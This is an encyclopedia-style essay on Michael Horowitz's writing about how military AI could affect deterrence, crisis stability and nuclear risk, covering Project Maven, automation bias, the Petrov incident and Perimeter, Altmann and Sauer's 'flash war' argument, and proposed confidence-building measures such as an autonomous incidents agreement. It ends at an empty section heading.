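# Michael Horowitz on how military AI could destabilize crises and deterrence

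## The 2018 article and the debate it entered

*The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence* is an article by the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect armed forces and relations between states. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for its work on nuclear danger, published it on April 23, 2018. Horowitz was then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and associate director of Perry World House, the university's center for global affairs. According to Perry World House, which he now directs, he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, and his portfolio included emerging capabilities.

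Horowitz's central claim is that AI, like electricity and the combustion engine, is a technology that makes many other machines possible, not a weapon. He concludes that its effect on war will depend on particular applications. So there may be no single answer to whether AI makes war more likely. An algorithm that schedules truck repairs and one that watches for incoming missiles could have opposite effects.

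The article opened a week-long series that the magazine ran with the Stanley Foundation, a US organization that works on peace and security policy. The Bulletin's *An expert collection on the military applications of AI* (2018) lists four further pieces, by Lora Saalman, William Regli, Kerstin Vignard and Peter Asaro, who called for regulating autonomous weapons. Saalman's piece, on China's nuclear posture, came out the day after Horowitz's. She had reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the writers worried mainly about false negatives, meaning real attacks that a warning system misses, unlike US military analysts. The two countries could therefore buy much the same technology to address different fears.

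### Deterrence and stability

Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. A government that could seize a neighbor's port in a day may decide not to if it expects the neighbor's allies to sink its fleet the week after. Deterrence depends on the response the attacker expects, so it can fail even when the defender is strong, if the attacker underestimates that strength.

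Deterrence between nuclear powers relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines are the usual example, because an enemy might destroy every airfield and missile silo a country has and still face the missiles aboard a submarine it never found. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI systems could reliably locate its submerged missile submarines.

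Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first for fear of being struck. Suppose two states each keep ten missiles in the open, and each missile carries three accurate warheads. Whoever fires first can use four missiles to hit all ten of the other's and still hold six in reserve. Even if neither government wants a war, both have reason to fear waiting. If both move their missiles onto submarines that nobody can find, they have much less reason to fear it.

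Strategic stability is the broader idea, a balance in which war, above all nuclear war, starts or escalates only by deliberate choice. The concepts are connected. For example, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warn that a state afraid of falling behind in AI might diversify its nuclear arsenal or turn to launch on warning, a policy of firing when it detects an attack, before the attack lands. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, his 2026 return to the subject, Horowitz came to treat confidence in second-strike capability as the factor most others depend on.

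### AI and great-power rivalry in early 2018

AI in 2018 was narrow, meaning that each system was built for a specific task, such as recognizing objects in images. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. Three days after Horowitz's article appeared, the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, published a survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). The survey classed every existing system as narrow and reported that experts generally agreed human-level ability across many tasks was decades away.

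In May 2018, Horowitz published a much longer treatment in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He too confined himself to narrow applications, because he thought them the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. This part has aged badly, since language models that write, program and plan within a single system arrived within a few years. This weakens his forecast more than his classification, because a system that can do many jobs is, if anything, closer to electricity than AlphaGo was.

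The Pentagon already had narrow AI in the field. It launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply commercial image-recognition software to drone video. Analysts in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria were spending hours watching footage for anything useful, and Maven's algorithms were meant to flag hostile activity for targeting. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress funded the project within two months, and the team had a prototype in combat by December. A normal Pentagon acquisition took an average of 91 months to get from first analysis to initial use. Maven began at 10 sites, with 30 planned by mid-2018. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identifies Maven as the US military's first operational system based on deep learning, which trains layered neural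 networks on large sets of examples.

Maven also showed how much the military depended on companies it did not control. The Pentagon's unclassified AI spending was just over $600 million in fiscal 2016, while US technology companies invested an estimated $20–30 billion that year. Google was one of Maven's contractors, and thousands of its employees called on it to give up the work. Some began to resign, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. On June 1, 2018, less than six weeks after Horowitz's article, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

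The Chinese government released a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan described AI as a strategic technology and mentioned building a first-mover advantage. That September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, suggested that competition over it could set off World War III. Horowitz's article opens with Putin's and Musk's remarks, along with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that AI might threaten humanity's existence. He sets all three aside as rhetoric and asks how actual applications of AI would affect militaries.

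Lohn and Geist (2018), researchers at the RAND Corporation, addressed the nuclear question more directly in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, a commentary the Bulletin published the month after Horowitz's. Putin had also spoken of threats that were hard to predict, and they argued that the gravest of those might involve nuclear stability. By July 2019, when Scharre (2019) surveyed the risks for the Stanley Center in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, at least two dozen countries had released national AI plans.

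### An enabler, like electricity

In his Texas National Security Review article, Horowitz starts his analysis by asking what kind of technology AI is and how it compares with past technological changes. A missile exists to damage a target, a telegraph to connect people at a distance, and a railroad to move things. Electricity has no single purpose and is used in all of them. He puts AI in the same category as electricity and gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies from another location. A version that flew itself could look exactly the same from the outside, because the difference would be in the software.

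If AI is an enabler, then having it does little by itself to determine which militaries benefit, and most of Horowitz's history is about armed forces that had the same tools and used them differently. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best operator of battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for them. The US and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield with its own striking power. In the mid-19th century, every European country could get railroads, rifles and the telegraph around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct forces quickly. In 1940, the French and British had tanks, radios and aircraft, as the Germans did, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together.

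Horowitz calls such changes in how a force organizes and fights "military innovations" and distinguishes them from the inventions that may prompt them. He wrote in May 2018 that no military had yet produced an innovation with AI by that standard, and that the use of AI in war had not yet reached the stage of the first tanks in World War I.

The electricity comparison was already common. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in January 2018 that AI would matter more than electricity did. A competing comparison was to nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), published on April 6 under the same title as the congressional survey, looked for lessons in four earlier cases of transformative military technology, including nuclear weapons. It made reducing catastrophic risk one of its three policy goals. The choice of analogy matters in practice because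 inspectors can count warheads and a treaty can cap them, but nobody has a good way to do either for AI, which is used in both maintenance software and missile defenses. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz (2025) still argues against the nuclear frame, saying that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) poses a harder challenge. It accepts the electricity comparison but complains that hardly anyone has followed it through, and it draws its evidence from electricity's military history. Electricity played a notable role in World War I, and its military uses multiplied between the wars. It strengthened armed forces through many applications, including communications, and also by raising industrial productivity, so that a country could produce more of everything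 it needed to fight. Ding and Dafoe grant that factors of the kind Horowitz had studied in earlier work affect whether a military adopts a particular innovation, but they argue that a strong civilian industry in the underlying technology affects all the innovations that draw on it. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the enabler thesis as Horowitz first put it. His claim that the effect depends on the application is true but compatible with almost any outcome. Ding and Dafoe's version at least gives analysts a place to look for an advantage, in the breadth of a country's AI industry as well as in what its generals do with any one product.

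### Uses and limits

In the article, Horowitz writes that militaries might want AI for greater speed and accuracy in everything from logistics to battlefield planning, and for help with human decision-making. His May 2018 article groups the possible uses by function, and the Congressional Research Service gives examples from the same spring that show how far each had developed.

AI can direct physical machines without a person steering them. In a US Navy test that ended in November 2016, five unmanned boats jointly patrolled a four-by-four-mile stretch of the Chesapeake Bay and intercepted an "intruder" vessel. AI can also process information, as Maven did with video. The US Army had IBM's Watson read data from 17 sensors on its Stryker armored vehicles to work out when each one needed maintenance. A third use is command and control, in which layers of algorithms might analyze large amounts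 of data, forecast events, and suggest actions to a commander or take them. This use was the least developed. The US Air Force's plan to coordinate operations across air, space, cyberspace, sea and land was still a concept, with war games due in 2018 to work out what it required. Command and control also bears most on stability, because it comes closest to the decision to fight.

Horowitz also cautions that AI might turn out to be more hype than reality, and that worries about safety and reliability could limit how militaries choose to use it. The second caution had solid technical grounds in 2018. A commercial self-driving car relies on satellite positioning, detailed maps and live traffic data. A military vehicle may have to drive off-road across badly mapped country while an enemy jams its signals, and a system trained with those inputs will do poorly there. Enemies also try to hack and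 spoof military systems, a threat few civilian products face to the same degree. A failure rate that is tolerable in a shopping app may also be too high for combat.

Unpredictability was a subtler problem. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one with moves that surprised expert players. Such moves are welcome in a board game, but a commander needs to know roughly what a system will do before relying on it. Horowitz expected operators to use narrow AI only where it proved at least as effective or reliable as the crewed or remotely piloted alternative.

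That thought may be too reassuring. It assumes that militaries will find the faults before they deploy the system, and will wait if they do. Rivalry makes both less likely. Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence community's research agency, said China's centralized push might lead to a big win, or to a big failure if China rushed into badly conceived applications. Competition could create the same risk for other countries.

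### Why Russia and China might gain more

The last part of the framework concerns international politics. Horowitz writes that AI offers the United States a way to keep its military superiority while possibly cutting costs and the risk to its soldiers. He argues that it offers others, "especially Russia and China", a possibly more valuable chance to disrupt that superiority. He adds that national competition in AI is at least as much about economic leadership as about anything else.

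A leading military has built its budgets, promotions and prestige around the current way of fighting, and the case for change is hard to make while it believes it is ahead. Horowitz saw signs of this in Washington. The US Navy's X-47B demonstrator could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and it might have led to a stealthy armed drone. The Navy instead put its money into the MQ-25, a drone that refuels piloted aircraft. Meanwhile, large numbers of cheap, networked machines could threaten the small fleets of expensive platforms in which the United States had invested most heavily.

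How much rivals would gain depends on how fast the technology spreads, and Horowitz describes two scenarios without choosing between them. If military AI grows mostly out of commercial AI, it should spread quickly, because companies publish their methods and copy one another, running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it, and any lead is short. Smaller powers such as Singapore could then be fast followers. But some of the most valuable applications, like software to manage a whole battle, may have no civilian counterpart. Those would be hard to copy, and the advantage would stay with the few states able to develop them. Even then, the United States could lose ground to a Chinese military that was quicker to develop such software or more willing to use it.

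Based on evidence from 2018, the argument fits China much better than Russia. The Congressional Research Service reports that China has few boundaries between companies, universities and the armed forces, and that it set up a commission in 2017 to speed the transfer of technology among them. But about half of China's data scientists had less than five years' experience, while about half of America's had more than ten. Russia aimed to make 30 percent of its military equipment robotic by 2025, but its defense budget fell by 7 percent in 2017, with more cuts forecast, and analysts rated its AI companies well below their American and Chinese counterparts.

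Horowitz expected governments to feel pressure to hurry whether military AI spread slowly or quickly. They would fear a rival's lead that they could not copy if it spread slowly, and would have to move fast just to keep up if it spread quickly. They would also struggle to judge a rival's progress, because a satellite can photograph a carrier under construction but cannot show how well a rival's algorithms work. Horowitz thought that governments in that position would assume the worst.

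## How speed, autonomy and uncertainty could upset a crisis

The 2018 article cites speed as one of AI's attractions for armed forces, and reliability problems and the uncertain course of research as reasons for doubt. In two 2019 papers, Horowitz examined how all three could affect a crisis. *When Speed Kills* covers autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Horowitz asks how their faster operation and the reduced human control over battlefield choices would affect deterrence and escalation, and how uncertainty about military AI complicates the answer. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) focus on nuclear weapons. They discussed an early draft at a Stanley Foundation workshop in January 2018, three months before the Bulletin article came out.

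Much of the second paper is about technology older than the current AI boom. It usually uses "autonomous system" to mean software that follows if-then rules written by people, like an airliner's autopilot. Its authors thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations and expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to use it there.

### Losing at machine speed

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, predicted that algorithms would push combat to "machine speed", a pace too fast for people to decide each step. An aircraft that spots a missile battery and turns away without waiting for a pilot gains a second or two. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such gains add up, so a force built around AI could run a whole campaign faster than one directed by people. Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which events move too fast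 for human decisions to keep up.

Crisis stability depends on how the slower side prepares. A government that expects a conventional war to last months has time to negotiate, call on allies or accept a limited defeat. If it could lose in days, and might not realize it was losing until the battle was nearly over, it has to settle much of its response in advance. A nuclear-armed state in that position might put its arsenal on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, or plan to strike first. It might also authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons, which is called pre-delegation. In his 2026 reassessment, Horowitz adds launch on warning to these options.

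These measures all guard against a disarming attack by removing a pause before launch. With pre-delegation, for example, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a colonel who has faulty radar data and has lost radio contact may be able to start a nuclear war.

The pressure can come entirely from drones and planning software in a conventional war, even if AI is kept away from nuclear weapons. Horowitz seems to have thought this the larger danger. According to Sullivan's *NTI Seminar*, which reports on a talk at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning further, and potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy.

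A large gap in conventional strength could add to the pressure even if the two sides differ little in speed. In the 1950s the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies, and a state facing far better robotic forces might do the same today. Two Russian strategists wrote in 2009 that robotic systems could one day match nuclear weapons in battlefield effect. But Horowitz and colleagues also allow that military AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces if it spreads quickly. A state that can defend itself with cheap drones has less need to threaten nuclear use.

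### When waiting looks worse than striking

A calculation made for this reference, not taken from Horowitz's papers, shows why fear of a fast defeat matters even if nobody has become more aggressive. Suppose a state in a crisis believes its rival will strike first with probability p. It would lose L if the rival struck first. If it struck first itself, it would still lose F, because the rival would hit back. If it waits, its expected loss is pL, so it strikes if pL is greater than F, that is, if p is greater than F/L.

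Let F be 80 and L be 100, so the threshold is 0.8. A government that sees an even chance of attack will wait, since its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 100, or 50. Now suppose its leaders come to fear decapitation, an opening attack that kills them or cuts them off from their forces before they can respond. Being struck first now looks twice as bad, so L rises to 200 and the threshold falls to 0.4. The government strikes because the expected loss is now 100 from waiting and 80 from striking, although its estimate of the rival's intentions has not changed.

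The model also shows why second-strike capability matters so much. F is high if the rival's submarines are sure to survive, and L is lower if the state's own are, because an attacker then gains less by going first. Once F is at least as large as L, striking first is not worthwhile at any value of p.

The model understates the danger by treating p as fixed, when the rival is making the same calculation and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. It overstates the danger in other ways. It allows only two choices, though real governments can also talk, disperse their forces or back down, and it gives no moral or political weight to starting a nuclear war beyond what F contains. Because nobody can measure p, a government has to guess it from ambiguous signs, and at machine speed it has less time to improve the guess.

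### Brittle software and trusting operators

An autonomous system can do exactly what its designers specified and still fail in a situation they did not foresee. Engineers call such software brittle. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in 2007, a software fault disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. An enemy can also exploit machine learning by feeding a neural network false images that it will classify with high confidence, or by tampering with its training data.

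Failures like these are most dangerous when one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous weapon could hit a regional command post with no indication that the post also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. An autonomous cyber tool might similarly enter nuclear networks by accident. The country that was hit would see an attack on its deterrent and have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it. A third country could also hack one side's weapons to widen the war.

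Keeping a person in charge of the decision to fire helps less than one might hope because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases people had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect information from the automated radar system. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

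In flight-simulator experiments that showed this bias, participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. An aid that is nearly always right may cause more of this bias than a poor one, because its users get so little practice at doubting it.

People can also trust a machine too little. In a different set of studies, participants chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and they lost faith in it faster than in people after a mistake. So we can infer little about a system's safety from a rule that a human must approve each strike. Its safety depends on how well the approver understands the system's faults and whether there is time to check.

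### Petrov and Perimeter

Two Soviet cases from the Cold War show what people and automation each contributed. Neither involved machine learning, as Horowitz points out.

In 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for alerting the leadership. A siren sounded, a large red screen flashed "launch", and the warning carried the system's highest confidence rating. Petrov later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at about even. He correctly reported a malfunction.

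Petrov's decision is rightly the standard example of human judgment preventing disaster. But he did not know that the alarm was false, and an officer with the same feeling during a real attack would have dismissed that alarm too. The episode shows the value of a person who can bring in context from outside the system, but not that people do this reliably. The display was also part of the problem. Horowitz and colleagues note that the satellites had measured a flash, and that a screen reporting a "flash" would have invited more doubt than one announcing a launch.

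Perimeter was a semi-automated system for retaliating after a strike that destroyed the Soviet leadership. Accounts differ, and some former officials say it never became operational. In the usual version, officers would switch it on in a crisis, and light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

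So a person still made the last decision, though a much more junior one than usual. Perimeter combined automation with pre-delegation, both described above as dangers, but its purpose was to let Soviet leaders wait. According to former officers, a leader who received an ambiguous warning would feel less pressure to "use or lose" the missiles if retaliation was certain even after his death. In the earlier calculation, Perimeter lowered L. It also created a new way for an accident to become a nuclear war, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

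*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI to keep its deterrent credible. Their argument has the same logic as Perimeter and would apply most strongly to a state that doubted its command system could survive a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues expected such insecure states to accept the most risk from automation.

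### Capabilities that rivals cannot count

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret from Washington. That was reasonable if the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, but a secret system cannot deter other governments. A government that wanted to deter with automated retaliation would need to prove that the automation existed. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window where the other driver can see it. A government that automates retaliation with software also gives up its ability to back down, but it has no way to show the other side that it has done so.

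Proving that a capability works could also weaken it. A state might show its rival an algorithm that finds hidden missile launchers, hoping to discourage an attack. The rival's engineers would then start to work out which decoys fool it. A state therefore has to reveal some capabilities for them to deter, even though revealing them stops them from working. Tanks and missiles pose this dilemma too, but less sharply, because they remain a threat after a rival has counted them.

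When governments cannot see each other's capabilities, they act largely on what they believe about them, and the case of submarines shows how far those beliefs can be from what is technically feasible. Some analysts feared that swarms of cheap underwater drones would make the oceans transparent. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to detect a submarine, identify it, track it for perhaps hours or days, pass the data along over short-range underwater links, and bring a weapon close enough to use. It would have to do this to every missile submarine in the fleet at nearly the same moment, because a single surviving missile could still destroy a city. Small drones have weak sensors and short-lived batteries, and the defender can jam, deceive or destroy them. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that people have probably overstated the threat.

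A government that believes its submarines are exposed may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority, even if they are not. Misjudging its own systems can be just as harmful. Leaders may avoid confrontations if they regard automation as unpredictable, or take risks they do not understand if they think it is safer than it is.

### Faster warning and more time

The most important counterargument is that faster software can give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. A ballistic missile takes between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, depending on where it is launched. If better software cut the time needed to confirm a launch from ten minutes to four, the president would have six more minutes to question the report or call the other side. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues add that a clearer picture of a rival's forces could reassure leaders that no surprise attack is under way.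 And if everyone knows that a surprise attack is unlikely to work, there is less reason to try one. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a similar argument that more accurate warning would make a missed attack less likely, and a first strike less likely to succeed.

Automation has already given the United States and Russia time of this sort. After the Cold War, the two countries reportedly stopped aiming their missiles at each other. They could do this partly because computers could restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly revert to their old targets in the United States, so an accidental launch would have been as deadly as before.

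The strength of the argument depends on what the software is trying to detect. A missile launch is a physical event, and satellites record real rocket launches during tests and space missions, though nobody has data on a mass nuclear attack. An intention to attack is far harder to detect, because there are no examples from which software could learn the signs, and a country preparing to strike first can look much like one that expects to be attacked.

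The Soviet Union tried to detect American intentions with a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn when a preemptive strike became necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' belief that Washington was seeking the ability to strike first, so the program's output seemed to confirm that belief. In 1983 Moscow allegedly placed forces on higher readiness because it feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack. More computing power would not have corrected the slanted reports, and it might have made the program's output more persuasive.

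Extra minutes also help only if the rival does not take them away. Automation that gives one side time to think can be harmful if both sides use it to react at machine speed. Horowitz and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but it probably deserved more space.

### Altmann and Sauer's darker forecast

Altmann and Sauer (2017) had already centered their analysis on that possibility in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons. They imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a severe political crisis. Each swarm's software must respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk losing the swarm. One side's software might misclassify sunlight glinting off metal as a rocket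 flame, or react to an opposing drone that malfunctions and swerves. It could then fire and start a war before any human knew there was a decision to make.

Their evidence comes from civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, high-speed trading programs helped send US share prices plunging, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose such a halt on rival states. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) makes the same point and warns of a "flash war".

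The analogy holds in one respect, because neither side can rehearse the encounter. Neither will share its software with the other, so testing a swarm alone reveals little about how two swarms will behave together. The analogy is weaker on frequency, since trading programs interact constantly, while hostile swarms with permission to fire would meet rarely, and only if governments chose to station them within range of each other. Altmann and Sauer limit the claim to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

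They also expect autonomous weapons to tempt governments into deliberate attacks, because the weapons spare soldiers' lives, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against in large numbers. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones. Drones of that size carry little explosive, but they could damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on.

Horowitz and his co-authors accept most of these mechanisms but are less sure of the result. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons are bound to increase instability, whereas the 2019 paper leaves the net effect on nuclear stability open because it depends on the application. This difference stems from a disagreement about military restraint. Horowitz and his colleagues expect militaries to be cautious, at least with nuclear weapons, because officers want to keep control of them. Altmann and Sauer expect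 competition to erode that caution. They can cite Work, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber warfare, but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force a rethink. For conventional weapons, Altmann and Sauer's view seems more plausible, since mistakes do less harm than with nuclear weapons and speed brings an immediate advantage.

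Altmann and Sauer therefore call for a legally binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons, which they acknowledge would be hard to verify. A remotely controlled drone may differ from an autonomous one by a single checkbox in the software, which the owner could untick for an inspection and tick again minutes after the inspectors left. Altmann and Sauer suggest instead that every relevant weapon carry a tamper-resistant recorder, so investigators could later check whether a human had chosen the target. Such records might discourage cheating, but they would come too late to reassure a government during a crisis.

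## What Horowitz recommended and what governments did

Horowitz presents his 2018 article as a set of "key issues for thinking about the military consequences" of AI. In it he advises policymakers on how to analyze the technology, saying they should judge each application by its likely consequences. He developed his proposals for agreements between governments from 2020 on.

In the last article in the same series, *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon*, Asaro argued for a rule that people must keep control over choosing and attacking targets. He was less concerned with how sophisticated a weapon's technology was than with whether its owner had handed those functions to an automated process, and what that did to human responsibility and dignity. According to a summary by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, if one country fielded such weapons, others could quickly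 follow, and the resulting arms races could be destabilizing.

Asaro did agree with Horowitz that it made little sense to speak of a single "AI arms race", since people used the phrase for everything from economic competition to automated cyberwarfare. But Horowitz doubted that formal arms control could work for such a general technology. "It's not like we had arms control for electricity," he said on a panel in March 2021, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). That doesn't quite answer Asaro, who wanted to regulate one use of the technology, much as governments banned poison gas without banning chemistry.

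Asaro's proposal ran into diplomatic trouble. He wrote just after a UN meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which 84 countries attended. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), Austria and other states proposed there that governments start negotiating a binding treaty. Nearly two years later, Asaro said in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that he was still working for such a treaty. Kerstin Vignard, another contributor to the Bulletin series, said on the 2021 panel with Horowitz that the prospects for hard regulation were slim. States had planned 25 days of talks for 2020 and 2021 but had held five by March 2021, and some governments had stayed away because part of the session was online.

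### Confidence-building measures

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) looked at confidence-building measures, which are arrangements for sharing information, giving notice or regulating conduct to prevent accidental war. These measures need no treaty and are usually less formal than arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union turned to them after the Cuban Missile Crisis, starting with a hotline between their leaders in June 1963.

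The 2020 article argues that states are unsure how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war until they have seen it in combat. Nobody knows, for instance, whether shooting down an uncrewed aircraft counts as an attack on the country that sent it. Governments could learn some of this by discussing such cases beforehand instead of finding out in combat. The article also cautions that the Cold War measures probably won't work again unless governments adapt them.

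Two more pieces appeared on January 12, 2021, eight days before Joe Biden became president. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, addressed the incoming administration. They saw a chance to reduce the risk of accidental conflict through international cooperation, while the United States still pursued military leadership. The other piece, CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre, goes through particular measures and their drawbacks. They offered the ideas for discussion and said they were not specifically advocating any of them. They took a list of four common types from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, and their own proposals supply examples for most of it:

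- **Information-sharing and communication.** Militaries could publish how they test AI systems, or talk directly about where they plan to send autonomous ones.
- **Inspections and observers.** This type is the hardest to apply to software.
- **Rules of the road for military operations.** Governments could agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces.
- **Limits on readiness and operations.** Governments could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, or agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers and submarines.

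Some of these recommendations could backfire even if they work. If the Pentagon explained how it tests AI, a rival might stop rushing out unsafe systems, but the rival might also build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only general procedures, which would limit that risk but probably also the benefit.

### How an incidents agreement would work

Their most concrete proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their navies, set up ways to signal ship movements, and arranged regular consultations.

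Suppose countries A and B both claim a reef, and A patrols it with uncrewed boats that steer themselves. Under the agreement, A has told B about the boats and fitted each with a distinctive light. Both countries have accepted that such boats must stay at least 500 meters from crewed ships and fire only if fired on. One night a boat misidentifies the lights of B's patrol ship as a channel marker, steers toward them and hits the ship, injuring two sailors.

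B's captain can see from the light that nobody was aboard, and B's navy calls A's on a hotline. A's duty officer says that nobody ordered the approach and that the other boats will return to port. B can check on radar whether they do. Officers from both navies meet later to work out what went wrong. Without an agreement, B's captain would have to guess whether A had ordered a ramming.

None of this proves that the collision was an accident. A could ram ships on purpose and blame the software. But repeated collisions would visibly break the rules, and B could count them. The CNAS paper describes this as a benefit of rules about behavior, because other countries can see what a drone does even though they can't see its programming.

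The agreement would therefore help most with mistakes by autonomous systems and with uncertainty about a rival's intentions. It would help less with the speed of fighting, because a phone call takes minutes and two armed drones could fight in seconds. A rule against firing first might help there, since designers can build it in before any crisis, but a malfunctioning drone could still fire first. A also has to be able to contact its boats to keep its promise to withdraw them. Militaries want autonomy partly so that vehicles can keep operating without a radio link, and a boat that has lost its link will continue its patrol whatever the officers agree.

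Earlier agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 on military encounters at sea and in 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous incidents continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both sides mostly kept to their understanding not to use firearms, which probably saved lives. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre cited the "perceived success" of the 1972 agreement. When Horowitz renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he wrote that the 1972 agreement had reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", and that a version for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime.

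World War I shows why such rules are more likely to hold in peacetime. The law of the sea at the time set rules for how warships could stop or attack merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which left them open to attack. Commanders therefore had a strong reason to break the rules, and the war eventually led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that keeps drones 500 meters from enemy ships would probably last about as long in a war.

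### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Altmann and Sauer's example of a checkbox in a drone's software shows how easily a country could cheat on a binding limit on autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre also call hidden programming a major hurdle. Markings like the light on A's boats don't solve this problem, because a country chooses what its markings indicate. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite another obstacle, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control generally: the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. Inspecting a drone's code would carry the same risk as showing a rival an algorithm as a deterrent.

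Horowitz and Scharre discuss a pledge by nuclear powers that only humans will decide to launch. Such a pledge could be worth making even if nobody can verify it. Cheating would do the other signatories little harm, they argue, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their own procedures. But the insecure governments most tempted by automated retaliation are the least likely to sign. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also stresses how hard agreements on AI are to verify, and recommends that states manage the risk partly by limiting themselves.

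### Policy from 2021 to 2024

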